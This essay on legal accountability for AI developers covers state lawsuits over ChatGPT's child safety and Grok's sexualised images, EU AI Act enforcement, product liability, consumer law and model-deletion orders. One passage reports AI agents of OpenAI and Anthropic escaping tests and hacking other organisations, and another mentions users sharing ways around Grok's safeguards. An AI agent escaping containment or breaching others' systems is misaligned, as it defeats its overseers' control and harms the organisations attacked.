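Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026 for misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe for children. The complaint relies on the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act and seeks at least $2.035 billion and stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Attorney General Dan Rayfield said no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), the state's announcement, refers to "multiple studies" of the harmful messages ChatGPT gives children.

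The Center for Countering Digital Harm says its 2025 *Fake friend* test is helping Oregon's case, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI can fairly reply that the test bypassed the account settings the company advertises to parents.

Oregon also says that the newer version for teenagers did not alert parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. In the tests with simulated teenagers, most parents received no alert but a few did, so the state will find it easier to prove that the alerts are unreliable than that they never work.

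Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October through the same lawyers. The main charge in those suits, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. OpenAI responded that it would continue to work with experts, and pointed to its parental controls and protections for minors.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. The defendants include SpaceX, the social platform X and the SpaceX subsidiary formerly called xAI, which develops Grok. Virginia's attorney general cited research by the same centre, which X had sued over earlier reports. The centre estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, and that 23,000 of them appeared to depict children (Willis, 2026, *Virginia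 sues SpaceX, Grok for AI-generated, nonconsensual sexualized images*).

The centre estimated these totals from a random sample of 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. Each sampled image therefore represented about 230, and the estimate of 23,000 came from about 100 images. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Even the lower figure would be very serious, so disputing the exact number would not help the defendants much.

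Virginia's complaint also includes evidence of the developer's decisions. It quotes the company's published instructions to Grok, which include "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that both suits rely heavily on investigations by news outlets. The audit showed the scale of the problem, but most of the account of how it arose came from other sources.

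Developers can often blame a separate deployer, but that is difficult here because related companies developed the model, offered it to the public and ran the platform where the images appeared. The companies blame the users instead. The developer says that it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that those people should be prosecuted. Users who requested illegal images are responsible for their requests. But Virginia alleges that the companies were slow to respond when users openly shared ways around Grok's limits, and that Grok lacked safeguards that other major developers had. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

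### The European Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Outside auditors could help the Commission decide where to use these powers, but the Act gives them little formal role. Only companies that build on a general-purpose model have a specific right to complain to the Commission about its provider. An official panel of scientists can send the Commission an alert. A charity with worrying test results can only pass them on, with no guarantee that anyone will act.

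The first cases may concern the AI agents of OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped from tests in 2026 and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The companies had disclosed the breaches themselves, so these cases would not show whether evidence from an outside audit is enough to start an investigation.

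The companies could argue that the Act does not apply because it exempts research. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The opposing argument is that letting an agent escape shows a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that affects only the company running it, but it is harder to justify once an agent has entered someone else's computers. Still, the outcome will depend on the Act's wording.

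### Why developers often escape responsibility

Several organisations may have contributed to the same harm. *Data Patching* (2026) notes that accountability requires an actor who can explain a problem or respond to it, which is easier to achieve for one bounded system than for a long chain of organisations. Courts can hold several parties responsible for one injury, but in an ordinary negligence case the victim must show that each was careless. To do that, the victim needs records from every party, and may not know who they all are.

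Research-only licences do little to help the people in the pictures, who usually cannot enforce them because a licence is an agreement between the curator and the person who downloads the data. The curator could sue a company that breaks the terms, but rarely has the money or a reason to sue. The curator can also point to the licence as proof that it never approved the commercial use. This defence is reasonable if the misuse was unexpected, but weak if the curator knows that companies are downloading the data.

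**Developers and deployers** can also blame each other. A developer may say it only sold a tool and the deployer made the decision, while the deployer says it trusted the developer's expertise. Courts have rejected some versions of both arguments. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens applications for many employers. Workday said the employers made the decisions, but in July 2024 a federal judge let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. That year, a Canadian tribunal also held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. It rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

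In some of these cases, the EU's AI Act treats a deployer that substantially changes a system as its developer. For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a substantial change at about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Someone who spends 15 minutes making a deepfake add-on falls far below that. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it released, but nobody has a model provider's duties for the add-on.

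Many audits have no legal standard to apply. New York City's law, for example, sets no minimum impact ratio. But a weak standard can be worse than none. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA analysis software, warns that an inadequate audit can lend credibility to an inadequate system. A developer could then cite its compliance in court as evidence that it had taken care.

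Finally, a failed test does not by itself support a claim for damages, because the 13-year-olds who asked ChatGPT about suicide were fictional. A real family would need evidence of what ChatGPT told their own child and how that contributed to the harm. If the harm occurred after the test was published, the test could help the family by making it hard for OpenAI to say that it could not have known about the problem.

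### Product liability

Product liability makes it easier to sue a manufacturer, because the victim must prove that a product defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive also makes audits more useful to victims. A person who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. An outside audit could make a claim plausible enough to obtain internal records that the auditor never saw. If the company refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove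 and the victim shows that it is likely.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. Suppose someone suffers a loss of €1 million, for which the deployer is 50% responsible, the developer 30% and another supplier 20%. If each company owed only its own share and the deployer went bankrupt, the victim would receive €500,000. Under the directive, the victim could collect the whole €1 million from the developer, which could then try to recover part of it from the others.

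Developers can object that this makes the richest company pay for other people's mistakes, and that it could discourage them from releasing models openly. The objection is persuasive when someone else altered the model in a way the developer could not control, but much weaker when only the developer could have fixed the fault. In either case, if one of the companies is bankrupt, someone else has to bear the loss, and the victim usually had the least control over the risk.

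The directive's larger weakness is that it does not cover discrimination or lost income on their own. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so the woman who never got an interview from the retail chain could not use it. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make negligence claims easier to prove, including some about discrimination, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many academic developers.

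US law on the subject is less settled, because courts have often treated software as a service and its output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. This was an early ruling, and other courts do not have to follow it.

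Whether a design is defective also depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Every chatbot will sometimes give a bad answer, so a single failure hardly proves a defect. An audit that compares several products can help by showing that a competitor's safeguards prevented the same failure. Virginia makes a similar comparison between Grok and other image generators.

### Consumer protection

Consumer-protection laws suit audit evidence better, because a state can sue over a false promise without proving that it injured a particular person. The state has to show what the company told customers and that it was misleading. Product tests can show that the company's statements were misleading, which helps explain why so many attorneys general have used these laws against OpenAI.

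The drawback is that a company's liability depends partly on its own advertising. A developer that promised nothing about safety might escape a claim that would succeed against a developer with better safeguards but ambitious promises. Some consumer laws also ban unfair practices, which reduces this problem, but unfairness is usually harder to define than a false statement. The people a system judges, such as job applicants, often aren't the developer's customers.

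The penalties may also be too small, and the money may not go to the people harmed. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, so 10,000 violations would cost the companies $25 million. It also wants them to give up profits connected with the alleged violations, which could be a stronger deterrent if the state can calculate those profits. Penalties normally go to the state, so a person whose picture someone altered with Grok may still have to bring a separate case.

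### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can order a company to delete a model trained on data it should not have used, a remedy often called algorithmic disgorgement. A fine alone would let the company keep the model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on its users' pictures, after accusing it of misleading users about the technology. In 2023, the commission applied the same remedy to a deployer, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, and banned it from using face recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years.

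Companies object that deletion is disproportionate for a large model. If 0.1% of the training data was unlawful, deleting the model would also destroy what it learned from the other 99.9%. This is a good argument when the developer made an honest mistake and can remove the effects of the data in some other way. It is less convincing when the developer knew that the data was unlawful, since it could treat a small penalty as a cost of training. The threat of deletion also gives developers a reason to keep accurate records of their data, so that they could train a replacement without the unlawful part.

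Auditors can rarely provide the proof needed for such an order. The source of the data was not in doubt in Everalbum's case, because the company had trained on its own users' pictures. But an outside test will usually be too weak to show that a closed model was trained on one person's photograph, so the court would have to rely on the developer's records or admissions. Ojewale and colleagues warn that in-house audits may rule out remedies such as disgorgement or abolishing a system, perhaps because a company's own staff are more likely to look for ways to fix it.

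Deletion works best when one company holds the only copy of a model. A deletion order against the developer of an open model would not reach the people who had already downloaded it, or the models they had built from it. Deletion can also destroy evidence that victims need for their own lawsuits. A court could avoid this by ordering the developer to take the model out of use at once but keep a sealed copy, with its training records, until those lawsuits are over.
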